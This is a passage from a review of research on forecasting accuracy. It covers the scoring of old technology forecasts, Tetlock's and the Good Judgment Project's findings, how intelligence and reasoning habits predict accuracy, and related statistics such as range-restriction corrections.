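| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 6 to 10 | Event close to the predicted date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | Event close to the predicted date | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 or more | Event close to the predicted date | 33–37% |
| Albright | 33 | Favourable average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
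| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | Working example exists, with partial credit | 76% |

Kott and Perconti also show that the accuracy score depends on what counts as a correct prediction. The score rose from 76% to 81% when they counted every statement that was at least half true as correct, and to 89% when they asked only whether the prediction had pointed to a promising line of research.

### Why these scores are weak evidence

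Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, but concluded that he could learn little from it or from the rest of this work. Vague wording is part of the reason. RAND's 1964 report predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasts had improved by then, but whether they were reliable depends on how much error a person will accept. The same report predicted wide access to a central store of data between 1971 and 1991. Early computer networks would satisfy this if "wide" means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the prediction was decades too early.

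Someone then has to decide what the forecaster meant, and the score depends on that decision. In Mullins's sample, only 22% of the forecasts needed no interpretation. In the NASA report with the 68% success rate, 79% of the forecasts needed a moderate amount of interpretation and the rest needed at least a little. The analysts therefore had plenty of room to score generously, though these figures don't show that they did.

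Experts also disagree about what has happened. One of the military predictions was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six assessors called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and another called it not true at all. Where opinions differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the assessors who knew most about the subject. This is reasonable, but another team could have reached different scores. Kott and Perconti also made cautious predictions bolder by removing the forecasters' caveats. For example, "It is possible, if research goes well, that X will be available" became "X will be available".

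Most of the old forecasts didn't include probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them or separate calibration from discrimination. Kahn and Wiener's are a partial exception, only because they mentioned betting odds.

We also don't know how hard the questions were. Kahn and Wiener's 45% would be extraordinary if well-informed people in 1967 had given most of the innovations a 5% chance, and poor if they had given them 80%. Open Philanthropy suggests two baselines, a poll of educated people taken at the time or an extension of the existing trend. But the poll can't be taken afterwards, and there is no trend to extend for something nobody has measured.

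Converting every forecast into a date also makes forecasters look less accurate than comparing levels would when a quantity changes slowly, because a small error in the level becomes a large error in timing. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, an error of under 3%, but the concentration didn't reach 380 until about 2005, which made the forecast five years out when measured as a date.

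All of these studies also start from predictions people made, so they leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti consider this the most serious limitation of their work, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may be worse off than one that expects a weapon that never arrives. A forecaster could list ten safe improvements to existing machines, miss the one invention that mattered, and still get a perfect score.

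Few of the original forecasters had much reason to be careful. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the results. The forecasters also rarely answered the same questions, so we can't tell from their results who was better. The 38% success rate within five years is therefore best treated as a rough warning against trusting the dates in technology forecasts, not as an estimate of the chance that any particular prediction will come true.

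### Too early or too late

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with the saying, now known as Amara's law, that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. This could happen when people expect steady growth from a technology whose adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If a product reaches 10% of its market after five years, 50% after ten and 90% after fifteen, someone who expects it to gain five percentage points every year will predict 25% after five years, which is far too high, and 75% after fifteen, which is too low.

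Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This doesn't properly test Amara's law, because the short-run optimism and long-run pessimism it describes would cancel out when all the forecasts are pooled. Mullins comes closer to testing it, because the forecasts in her study were all for at least ten years ahead. At that distance, the law implies that events should arrive sooner than expected, but the errors were again split about equally between too early and too late.

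Both results have a serious gap, because the error in a date can only be measured if the event took place. In Mullins's sample, 236 of the 423 predicted events had taken place. An invention predicted for 1984 that had still not appeared in 2018 is at least 34 years late, but it is left out of the calculation. Some of the missing forecasts were about things like growth rates, for which "late" means little, but leaving out failed inventions makes forecasters look less optimistic than they were.

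Only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts analysed in the RAND study had come true. Those 19 events happened on average about six years earlier than predicted, though part of this gap may be an error of interpretation, since some of the predicted devices seem to have already existed in 1964. The experts were apparently too optimistic about most of the breakthroughs but too cautious about the ones that worked, so looking only at the successes would make them seem pessimistic.

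Amara's law is also about the size of a technology's effect, while most of these forecasts were about when something would first exist. A device can appear on schedule and take another 20 years to have much effect. The part of the law about short-term overestimation is also not dependable at five years, since the wind specialists surveyed in 2015 greatly underestimated how far costs would fall by 2019. Making every predicted date later to allow for hype would sometimes make a forecast worse.

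The COVID-19 vaccines are a well-known case of a milestone reached earlier than predicted. The fastest vaccine developed before 2020, for mumps, had taken about four years. In the spring of 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on infectious diseases, estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine would take 12 to 18 months, which many people considered optimistic. The British regulator authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine that December, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome.

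A forecaster who relied on the historical record would have been wrong by about three years about when a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive. In the past, companies had run the stages of testing one after another and built factories only once they had good results. In 2020 governments paid for production in advance and companies overlapped the stages of their trials. The virus was also spreading so widely that the trials soon had enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. The case shows that money and urgency can bring a milestone forward by years when the science is nearly ready. But it is a single case, which people remember because it went well, so it can't show that experts usually do better than historical averages.

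### What political forecasts add about distance

Studies of political forecasting have the probabilities, precise questions and comparisons that the technology studies lack. But they cover elections, wars and economies, so their results may not apply to technology.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts by 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For each question, they assigned probabilities to a set of answers that covered every possibility. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. The baseline for comparison is blind guessing, which would give each of these answers one chance in three.

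The experts were somewhat better than the blind guesser at discrimination but worse calibrated, because they were overconfident. They were about as accurate on countries outside their speciality as on those within it. Simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue, did better than both the experts and the blind guesser, and formal statistical models did better still.

Tetlock wrote that expert accuracy "declined toward chance", but his results are often summarised as showing that it falls to chance after five years. He compared forecasts of one or two years with forecasts of mostly three to five. Muehlhauser, in a report for Open Philanthropy, writes that the difference between the two groups was smaller than that summary had led him to expect. This may be partly because the experts were not far above chance even on the shorter forecasts, so their accuracy had little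 room to fall. At most, the results show that political experts forecast poorly at both distances and somewhat worse at the longer one.

Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later tournament, were about events one to six months away, but some stayed open for over a year. An unpublished report on the project measured how well participants distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't, at different distances. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better, and were about as accurate at that distance as at 125 days.

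This is the clearest evidence that forecasters differ in how far ahead they can predict. It suggests that the best forecasters' accuracy falls slowly, at least in the first year, and Muehlhauser thinks the results are also compatible with a slow decline at longer distances. But two points can't establish the shape of a curve, and even 375 days is only a fifth of five years. Questions that stay open for a year may also differ from those that close within weeks. For example, a question about whether a long-serving president will still be in office stays easy much further ahead than one about a vote in parliament.

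Some of Tetlock's original forecasts looked up to 25 years ahead and have since come due. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by Tetlock and colleagues, analyses forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would run after 5, 10 and 25 years. These things rarely change, so a forecast of "no change" is usually right, and the useful comparison is between specialists and other forecasters.

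Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. The two subjects may differ because a country that wants a bomb needs reactors or enrichment plants, which take years to build, and specialists can follow their construction. The Soviet Union, by contrast, broke up within months, so few people had time to revise their forecasts.

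## How strongly intelligence test scores predict forecasting accuracy

More intelligent people seem to forecast slightly better. In the Good Judgment Project, scores on tests of cognitive ability explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The figure is probably higher for the general population, because the project attracted few people with low scores. The evidence comes from forecasts of politics, prices and people's own survival, mostly over short periods.

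### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament between five university-based research groups. IARPA set the questions, and each group tried to get the most accurate answers from its own volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, at the University of Pennsylvania, beat the other groups two years in a row.

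Mellers and colleagues, who ran the project, recruited people through professional societies, alumni associations, research centres and science blogs. Participants first spent about two hours on tests of ability, thinking style and political knowledge. They then chose which questions to forecast, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by the end of November 2011, and could change their forecasts until a question closed. The project paid the same amount to everyone who answered at least 25 questions in a season, regardless of accuracy, and published rankings of the most accurate forecasters.

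The analysis covers 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions across the tournament's 199 questions. The researchers first checked whether some people were consistently better than others, because no test could predict accuracy if accuracy were luck. They picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after 25 questions had closed, then followed both groups through the remaining 174. The best group stayed ahead for the whole two years.

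They then correlated each person's Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, with test results, working conditions and habits. Lower Brier scores are better, so a negative correlation means people who scored higher on a measure tended to make more accurate forecasts.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.15 |
| Extended Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.14 |
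| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Ability tests combined | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Frequency of updating | −0.49 |

The paper's text also gives a correlation of 0.59 between political knowledge and accuracy. This is a mistake, since the paper's table shows that 0.59 is the correlation between the two knowledge tests.

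Ability predicted accuracy about as well as political knowledge did, and less than half as well as frequent updating. It is harder to compare with training and teamwork, because Mellers and colleagues assigned people to those conditions at random, so the correlations reflect what training and teamwork did. Intelligence can't be assigned, so its correlation with accuracy could partly reflect something else. One such factor may be persistence, since people who spent longer on the Raven's test also tended to forecast better, with a correlation of 0.12.

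Ability still predicted accuracy when Mellers and colleagues accounted for knowledge, training, teamwork and open-mindedness. Among people who were alike in these respects, those one standard deviation higher in ability were on average 0.18 standard deviations more accurate (the standardised coefficient was −0.18, negative because lower scores mean greater accuracy).

More intelligent forecasters also updated their forecasts more often. In the researchers' statistical model, about a third of the effect of ability on accuracy came from this more frequent updating. That part of the advantage may be of little use to someone who can't revise a five-year forecast. However, ability also predicted the accuracy of people's first forecasts on each question, so more intelligent people seem to start with better estimates too.

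### How much difference a correlation of 0.22 makes

Variance is the usual measure of how much people differ, and squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other explains. The square of 0.22 is 0.048, so ability explains about 5% of the variance in accuracy. The remaining 95% reflects other factors, including luck.

This figure makes the relationship look useless, which it isn't. It may be more helpful to imagine choosing two forecasters at random and betting that the one with the higher test score will be more accurate. If ability and accuracy are both normally distributed, with a correlation of r between them, the chance of winning the bet is:

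0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

Here arcsin is the inverse of the sine function, in radians. For a correlation of 0.22:

0.5 + 0.222/3.142 = 0.571

The more intelligent of two forecasters is more accurate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if intelligence made no difference. The one who updates their forecasts more often would be more accurate roughly 66% of the time.

The odds improve when the difference in ability is large. Someone two standard deviations above the group's average, which is about the top 2%, would be more accurate than someone two standard deviations below it about 74% of the time. But most pairs of people are much closer in ability, so test scores would be little help in choosing between two well-qualified advisers. They would be more useful to an organisation hiring hundreds of forecasters. If it hired only people in the top half on ability, its average forecaster would move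 from the 50th percentile of accuracy to about the 57th.

The correlation between Raven's scores and Brier scores also weakened during the tournament, from −0.22 on the first 50 questions to −0.10 on the last 50. For two forecasters picked at random, this lowers the chance that the one with the higher Raven's score is more accurate from about 57% to 53%. Mellers and colleagues found similar results when they compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions.

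The researchers had planned this comparison to help settle a dispute among psychologists. Some think exceptional performers in fields such as chess need exceptional intelligence. Others think that, above a moderately high level of intelligence, practice matters much more. The fall in the correlation supports the second view, since participants had two years of practice and the project regularly told them their scores. But intelligence still had some effect at the end, and it may have helped less with the later questions because they were different.

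If practice explains why the correlation fell, the higher correlation from the early questions may be the better guide to five-year forecasts. Someone who forecasts battery prices five years ahead has to wait five years to learn how wrong they were. They might make only a handful of such forecasts in a career, so they have little chance to make up for lower ability through practice.

### Why the link may be stronger in the whole population

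The size of a correlation depends on how varied the sample is. Battery size predicts driving range well across all electric cars, but poorly among those with batteries of 70 to 75 kilowatt-hours. A larger battery still adds range in that narrower group, but battery size varies too little for its effect to stand out from those of weight, shape and tyres. Statisticians call this range restriction.

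The forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were similar to one another in intelligence. All had a degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short version of Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test they averaged 2.10, nearly the same as the 2.18 in an earlier study of MIT students.

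A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be in a more varied group:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of ability in the wider population divided by its spread in the sample. Nobody measured this ratio for the tournament, so any value is an assumption. Suppose that the population's standard deviation is 1.5 times the sample's:

0.22 × 1.5 / √(1 − 0.048 + 0.109) = 0.32

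The more intelligent of two people chosen at random from the population would then be more accurate about 60% of the time. If the population's spread were twice the sample's, the correlation would be 0.41 and the figure would be about 63%. These calculations are only illustrations. They assume that accuracy rises with ability at the same rate everywhere on the scale, and that people who joined the tournament differ from others only in ability. The participants were probably also more interested in world affairs and more willing to work on forecasts for little pay.

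Imprecise tests also weaken the measured correlations, because a person's score varies randomly from one day to the next. A test's reliability is roughly the correlation between scores on two versions of it taken on different days. It was 0.71 for the Raven's test, 0.55 for the short Cognitive Reflection Test and only 0.11 for the numeracy test, so the low correlation between numeracy and accuracy doesn't mean that numeracy is unimportant.

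The forecasters' accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88. To estimate the correlation between perfectly measured pattern reasoning and perfectly measured accuracy, one divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) = 0.29

This correction helps show whether intelligence matters, but it doesn't help a recruiter choose forecasters, because the recruiter has only the imperfect test. Applying both corrections, again assuming the population's spread is 1.5 times the sample's, gives a correlation of roughly 0.4, which means ability would explain only about a sixth of the variance in accuracy.

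### Test scores compared with a track record

IARPA ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, in which research groups tried to combine human judgement with computer models. This time IARPA assigned the volunteers to groups at random. One group, SAGE, included Pavel Atanasov and Mark Himmelstein, who wrote *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), a review of research on finding good forecasters.

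In 2018 the SAGE researchers analysed 326 unpaid volunteers, who forecast up to 188 political and economic questions that stayed open for 68 days on average. The volunteers took tests of cognitive reflection, numeracy, pattern reasoning and continuing number series. Their test scores, together with their thinking style, political knowledge, age, sex and education, explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between them. More intelligent people again made better forecasts, but this time the best predictor among the tests was cognitive reflection, not pattern reasoning. So there is little reason to think that any one test measures a special talent for forecasting.

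In 2019 the group repeated the study with 547 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The new study used 398 questions and a shorter set of tests. Only 11% of the participants had a bachelor's degree, while everyone in the Good Judgment Project had one. Test scores and personal characteristics still predicted accuracy, explaining 11% of the differences between participants.

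The second result matters because the link held among people who had joined for money rather than out of interest in world affairs. However, the link did not appear stronger, as one might expect in a less selective group. This is only weak evidence against the range restriction argument, because the researchers used fewer ability tests in 2019 and a group with few degree holders doesn't necessarily have a wide range of ability.

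In both years, by the time 20 questions had closed, people's record on earlier questions predicted their accuracy better than their test scores did. After 80 questions in the 2018 tournament, models that combined the track record with test scores and personal characteristics explained between 34% and 57% of the differences in accuracy on later questions, depending on how the researchers calculated the track record. A simple average produced the lowest figure. Item response theory, a method that examiners use to score tests, produced the highest. It gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones. The researchers also adjusted it for timing, because a forecast made the day before a deadline is easier than one made three months earlier.

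A track record probably predicts future accuracy so well because it reflects everything that makes someone accurate, including knowledge, effort and judgement as well as intelligence. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the ways of identifying good forecasters into five groups and list them roughly from most to least informative: past accuracy, agreement with other forecasters, behaviour such as frequent updating, tests of ability and personality, and measures of expertise.

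However, past accuracy takes time to measure. An organisation judging people on 20 resolved five-year questions would have to wait at least five years. It could instead use their record on questions that resolve sooner, but only by assuming that the same people are good at both. Ability tests can be given immediately, which makes them more useful for choosing long-range forecasters than their place in the ranking suggests.

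A forecaster's agreement with others can also be measured before the outcome is known. A crowd's average usually beats most of its members, so people whose forecasts are consistently close to it tend to be accurate themselves. In technology, however, this method can underrate forecasters who correctly disagree with the crowd. If nearly everyone thinks a car battery that charges in five minutes is decades away, an engineer who correctly expects it in four years will look like a poor forecaster until it arrives.

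### Inflation forecasts by Finnish men

Forecasting tournaments attract unusual people, but Finland has test scores for a much broader group. Military service is mandatory for men, and the armed forces give recruits a 120-question test at about age 19. Weber, an economist who has studied these records, says in a presentation that the forces convert the results to a nine-point scale, with the lowest 4% of men at 1 and the highest 4% at 9.

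In *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (2023), Francesco D'Acunto, Weber and two colleagues matched the scores to surveys in which men said how much they expected prices to rise over the next year. Men with above-median scores had forecast errors 50% lower than those of other men. In an earlier version of the paper, errors fell steadily as both verbal and quantitative scores rose, with no sign of a threshold above which extra intelligence stopped helping.

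The 50% difference and the 5% of variance measure different things. The first compares the average errors of two large groups, and the second measures how well test scores predict an individual's accuracy. A few people who expect prices to rise by 30% can greatly increase their group's average error, and D'Acunto and colleagues found that men with higher scores were less likely to give implausible answers. If the standard deviation of the errors was 1.5 times their average, a 50% gap between the upper and lower halves would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.28. The Finnish result may therefore be quite close to the corrected estimates for the Good Judgment Project.

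Some of the gap seems to come from differences in knowledge. In controlled tasks, D'Acunto and colleagues found that people with lower scores often didn't understand what inflation is, and thought of the prices of particular goods instead of prices in general. They were also worse at forecasting quantities that tend to return to their average. For example, if inflation usually stays near 2% and jumps to 6%, it will probably fall back somewhat, but someone who doesn't notice this pattern may expect it to stay at 6% or rise further.

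The link remained when the researchers compared men with similar education and income. It was stronger among men without a university degree, and disappeared only among those with degrees in economics or business. Perhaps knowing how inflation behaves can substitute for the ability to work it out, or these men's scores may have been too similar to reveal a link. If the first explanation is right, intelligence should matter most when people forecast subjects they haven't studied.

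### English adults' estimates of their own survival

Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, studied people's forecasts of their own survival, which have a much longer horizon. His sample was 3,946 people over 50 from a nationally representative English survey, who gave up to nine interviews between 2002 and 2019. The survey asked for the chances, from 0 to 100, that they would live to a certain age (*Anticipated Survival and Health Behaviours in Older English Adults*). That age was 75 for people aged 65 or younger, and between 80 and 100 for older people, so nearly everyone under 85 was forecasting at least ten years ahead.

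Dawson compared people's predictions about their lifespan with the official probabilities for their age and sex. He measured IQ with tasks including memory tests, number puzzles and word-finding. People with higher IQs gave answers closer to the official figures, and their answers varied less from one interview to the next. People with lower IQs made larger errors in both directions, although Dawson told Dolan (2025), in *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*, that he had expected them to be too optimistic.

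Dolan reports that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each extra standard deviation of IQ. Dawson's estimates from people's genes match that figure, but his estimates from their test results are mostly closer to 10%. Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better* reports that the bottom 2.5% by IQ made errors more than twice as large as those of the top 2.5%. These groups are nearly five standard deviations apart, so even a 10% difference per standard deviation would make the bottom group's errors about 1.6 times as large as the top group's.

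The main weakness is that Dawson compared people's answers with official figures instead of with how long they lived. Intelligent people tend to live longer. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* followed Scottish children who took a test at age 11 and found that about 65% of the top fifth reached 79, compared with about 45% of the bottom fifth. Someone with a low IQ who gives a figure below the official one may therefore be right, but Dawson's method would count the difference as an error. The average answer was about six percentage points below the official figures, so the method could make people with lower IQs look like worse forecasters than they are.

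Differences in life expectancy probably don't explain the whole result. Dawson adjusted for health, smoking, drinking and how long people's parents had lived, which should remove some of those differences. Also, among people whose answers were above the official figure, those with higher IQs made smaller errors. If life expectancy were the whole explanation, they should have made larger errors, because they had good reason to expect to live longer than average.

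American data offer some support for using official figures as a benchmark. *Who can predict their own demise* compares older Americans' stated chances of living to 75 with whether they did, and reports that these predictions were less accurate than probabilities based only on age and sex. They were even less accurate than a forecast of 50% for everyone. On average, people who stay close to the official figure should therefore do better than those who don't, even though it is wrong for many individuals.

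Dawson also used Mendelian randomisation, a method based on genetic data, to test whether intelligence itself improves forecasts. Chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child inherits, much like assigning people to groups by coin toss. Dawson gave each person a score based on variants that earlier research had linked to IQ. He estimated how strongly this score predicted IQ and forecast errors, then used the two estimates to calculate the effect of IQ on errors. The method works only if the variants affect forecasts solely through IQ.

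That is a demanding assumption. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long, indirect, and densely mediated by experience* points out that the effects of genes on IQ are closely entangled with people's surroundings. For example, Dierker and Conley, in *Do Children's Genes Evoke Educational Expectations*, found that teachers' encouragement accounted for about a quarter of the effect that genes linked to cognitive traits had on how far children went in education. Someone with the right variants might therefore get more encouragement and more schooling, and learn to handle percentages better than someone else with the same IQ. Parents who pass on these variants may also provide a home with more books and more conversation. Differences in which variants people inherit are random only between siblings, and Dawson compared people from different families.

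He tried to deal with this by adjusting for people's education and wealth and their parents' education and occupation, which barely changed the estimate. But he also found that, among people with the same measured IQ, genetic variants linked to educational success still predicted slightly smaller errors in several versions of the analysis. Genes may improve forecasts through other traits too, such as patience, or the tests may have measured IQ imperfectly. The genetic evidence makes it more likely that intelligence improves forecasts but doesn't prove it, and the estimate of 20% may be too high.

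None of these researchers tested five-year forecasts of technology. Intelligence might matter less for those, because more unpredictable things can happen in five years, and chance weakens the link between any ability and accuracy. It might also matter more, because there is so little feedback for less intelligent forecasters to learn from.

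## What else makes forecasters accurate: reasoning habits, training, teams and averaging

Good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened before, then adjust by the right amount when they learn something new. In recent studies, these habits predicted accuracy even among people with similar intelligence test scores. Short training courses and teamwork also made forecasts more accurate. Averaging many people's forecasts helps too, but it doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes. These studies measured the forecasters as well as their forecasts, but most of their questions were about politics and economics and resolved within a year.

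### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

A tournament takes months to identify good forecasters. Mark Himmelstein and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a one-hour test, which they describe in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*. The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. Scores on it explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy about many kinds of events, a correlation of 0.87. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two people picked at random would be more accurate about 83% of the time.

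The forecasting questions are about figures that governments and companies publish regularly. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, gives the example of how much US food prices would rise over the year to May 2024. Test-takers give five estimates in ascending order, which show how uncertain they are as well as what they expect. The researchers divide each error by how much the figure has varied in the past, so that they can compare errors on petrol prices with errors on house prices.

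In the main study, 1,194 people answered several rounds of questions. The researchers used three rounds to predict accuracy in two others, which were about a month apart. They had registered this split in advance, so they couldn't pick the one that gave the best result. But part of the 75% reflects people's forecasting record, because the test includes forecasts. Nobody can score those until the outcomes are known, and the hour doesn't include that wait.

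The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. Two-thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only from the top quarter would have rejected the other third, despite their accuracy over a long tournament.

In the test, two skills also predicted forecasting accuracy, even when the researchers accounted for traditional measures of general intelligence. They were sensitivity to base rates (how often something has happened in comparable cases) and Bayesian reasoning (changing a probability by as much as new evidence justifies).

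### Starting from a base rate

Suppose a carmaker promises that by a certain date it will start selling a car that recharges in five minutes, and that companies have met the deadlines in 20% of comparable product announcements. A forecaster then learns that the carmaker has begun trial production of the battery. She judges this news to be three times as likely if the car will be on time as if it won't.

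Out of 100 such announcements, 20 would be on time and 80 late. If trial production had begun by this stage for 60% of the punctual products and 20% of the late ones, that would be 12 punctual products and 16 late ones. The chance that this car is one of the punctual ones is:

12 / (12 + 16) = 43%

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The base rate gives odds of 20 to 80. Multiplying by three for the evidence gives 60 to 80, which is again 43%.

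A forecaster who ignored the base rate would see evidence favouring punctuality by three to one and say 75%. If the correct probability is 43%, her expected Brier score is 0.70, worse than the 0.50 she would get by answering 50% without looking at any evidence. A forecaster who ignored the evidence and stayed at the base rate of 20% could expect 0.59, which is better than 0.70 but still worse than the 0.49 for saying 43%.

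A second piece of news, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the probability to 69%. But an article that only repeats the carmaker's press release adds almost no evidence, and a forecaster who counts it as new will become overconfident.

Deciding which announcements are comparable is harder than the arithmetic. If the forecaster looked only at new types of battery and found that companies had delivered 5% of them on time, the same news would raise the probability to just 14%. Knowledge of batteries may help more with choosing the comparison group than with the calculation. An unprecedented technology may have no close comparison, so the forecaster has to use a broader group or average several groups.

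Atanasov and Himmelstein report two studies in which forecasters who often mentioned comparable cases in their written explanations were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Those who wrote more about the future were less accurate. Looking for comparisons may help, but people who do so may also have other good habits that explain their accuracy.

Another skill is keeping probabilities consistent. Someone who gives a 60% chance that the five-minute car will go on sale by 2030 can't sensibly give a 50% chance that it will by 2032. In one of the studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, scores on a consistency test correlated at −0.50 with Brier scores, so more consistent people tended to be more accurate. Consistency is especially useful for judging long-range forecasts because anyone can check it on the day the forecasts are made, though even perfectly consistent forecasts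 can be wrong.

### Which mental tests reveal the most

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, looked for the tests that best identify good forecasters in the least time. They recruited 170 people on Facebook, gave them tests that produced 20 scores, and asked them to forecast 15 quantities in areas such as politics, economics and entertainment. People with higher average test scores made smaller forecasting errors, with a correlation of −0.70. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was about −0.67, so test scores explained about 45% of the variance in accuracy without using any record of past forecasts.

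The most informative tests were Raven's matrices, a Bayesian reasoning task and a test of denominator neglect, the tendency to look at the number of successes and ignore the number of attempts. For example, many people prefer a 9 in 100 chance of winning a prize to a 1 in 10 chance, because nine is more than one. A technology forecaster might likewise be more impressed by nine successful battery start-ups out of 100 than by one out of ten.

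Raven's matrices took 11 minutes on average, while the tests of denominator neglect and cognitive reflection took two or three minutes each. All the tests together took about 103 minutes, but a subset that took 17 minutes still gave a correlation of −0.61.

Merkle and colleagues also simulated an adaptive version, which chooses each person's next test based on their results so far, as some university entrance exams do. Most people would have taken the tests in a similar order, so a fixed order would work nearly as well. The correlation between test scores and forecasting accuracy stopped improving after about an hour of testing.

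The tests were generally better at telling weak performers apart than strong ones. In the researchers' model, a typical person with proficiency θ scores this fraction of the maximum on a test:

1 / (1 + e^−(β + αθ))

Here θ is the number of standard deviations above or below average, β is how easy the test is, and α is how sharply it separates people. If α and β are both 1.5, the expected scores are 50% for someone one standard deviation below average, 82% for an average person, 95% for someone one standard deviation above average, and 99% for someone two above. The first two people differ by 32 points and the last two by only 4, so mental tests may be more useful for rejecting poor forecasters than for finding the very best.

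These correlations are about three times as large as the 0.22 between ability and accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, probably in part because the participants varied more in ability. Scores on pattern reasoning and cognitive reflection correlated at 0.55 among the 170 people from Facebook, compared with 0.38 in the project. A higher correlation is what one would expect in a more varied group, though the tests were not identical. Averaging 20 scores also gives a more precise measure than a few short tests.

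The forecasting tasks also differed. Tournament participants could follow the news and revise their forecasts for months, so effort had more time to improve their accuracy. Some participants in the newer studies may also have rushed through both the tests and the forecasts, which would have lowered their test scores and their accuracy together and made ability look more important than it is.

Base-rate sensitivity and Bayesian reasoning may also not be separate from intelligence. Among the 170 people, Raven's scores correlated at 0.58 with denominator neglect scores and at 0.45 to 0.48 with Bayesian reasoning scores. Any single intelligence test is imprecise, so a second reasoning test can improve predictions just by measuring intelligence again. If people can learn these skills in an hour, that would be better evidence that they are distinct from intelligence, since an hour's teaching is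 unlikely to make anyone more intelligent.

### Where intelligence offers little protection

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own side. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West studied it in American university students in 2008. They told some students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and asked whether the United States should ban it. They told others the same about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and asked whether Germany should ban it. About three-quarters supported banning the German car, but only about half supported banning the American one. Students with higher scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, were about as biased as the rest. Stanovich and West found similarly weak links between ability and myside bias in other experiments.

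In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that ability can make this bias worse. They showed people a small table of results and asked what it implied. People had to compare proportions to get the correct answer, because comparing the raw counts led to the opposite one. More numerate people did better when the table was about a skin cream. When the same numbers were about gun control, numerate people did well if the correct answer suited their politics but much less well if it didn't, so the gap between political camps was widest among the most numerate.

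The claim has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). People again favoured answers that suited their politics, but the tendency did not grow steadily with numeracy. Any effect of numeracy appeared only at the highest levels. It is safer to conclude that intelligence offers little protection against myside bias than that it makes the bias worse.

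None of these experiments measured forecasting accuracy, but the bias could easily affect technology forecasts. A battery engineer, for instance, might look hard for flaws in a rival's test results and accept her own company's more readily. Her expertise would help her find flaws, but it wouldn't make her check her own company's results as closely.

Asking people whether they are open-minded is a poor way to find accurate forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that self-described open-mindedness correlated only weakly with accuracy in two tournaments (0.10 and 0.15) and not at all in a third. In Tetlock's early research on political experts, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea. But a questionnaire measuring this difference did not significantly predict accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

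Forecasters' behavior is a better guide to their accuracy. Mellers and colleagues had already found that people who updated frequently tended to be more accurate. Atanasov and Himmelstein add that people who typically made larger revisions on one set of questions tended to be less accurate on another set, with a correlation of 0.45 between revision size and error. Large revisions may mean that someone overreacts to news or that their first forecasts were poor. Organizers of a long-range tournament can measure this habit within months, well before any of the questions resolve.

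### Training and teamwork

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes two courses from the first year. One covered probability, including base rates, simple statistical models, averaging and common biases. The other taught people to build scenarios by questioning their assumptions, identifying the main causes and considering the best and worst cases. The project later merged the two and revised the material after observing its best forecasters.

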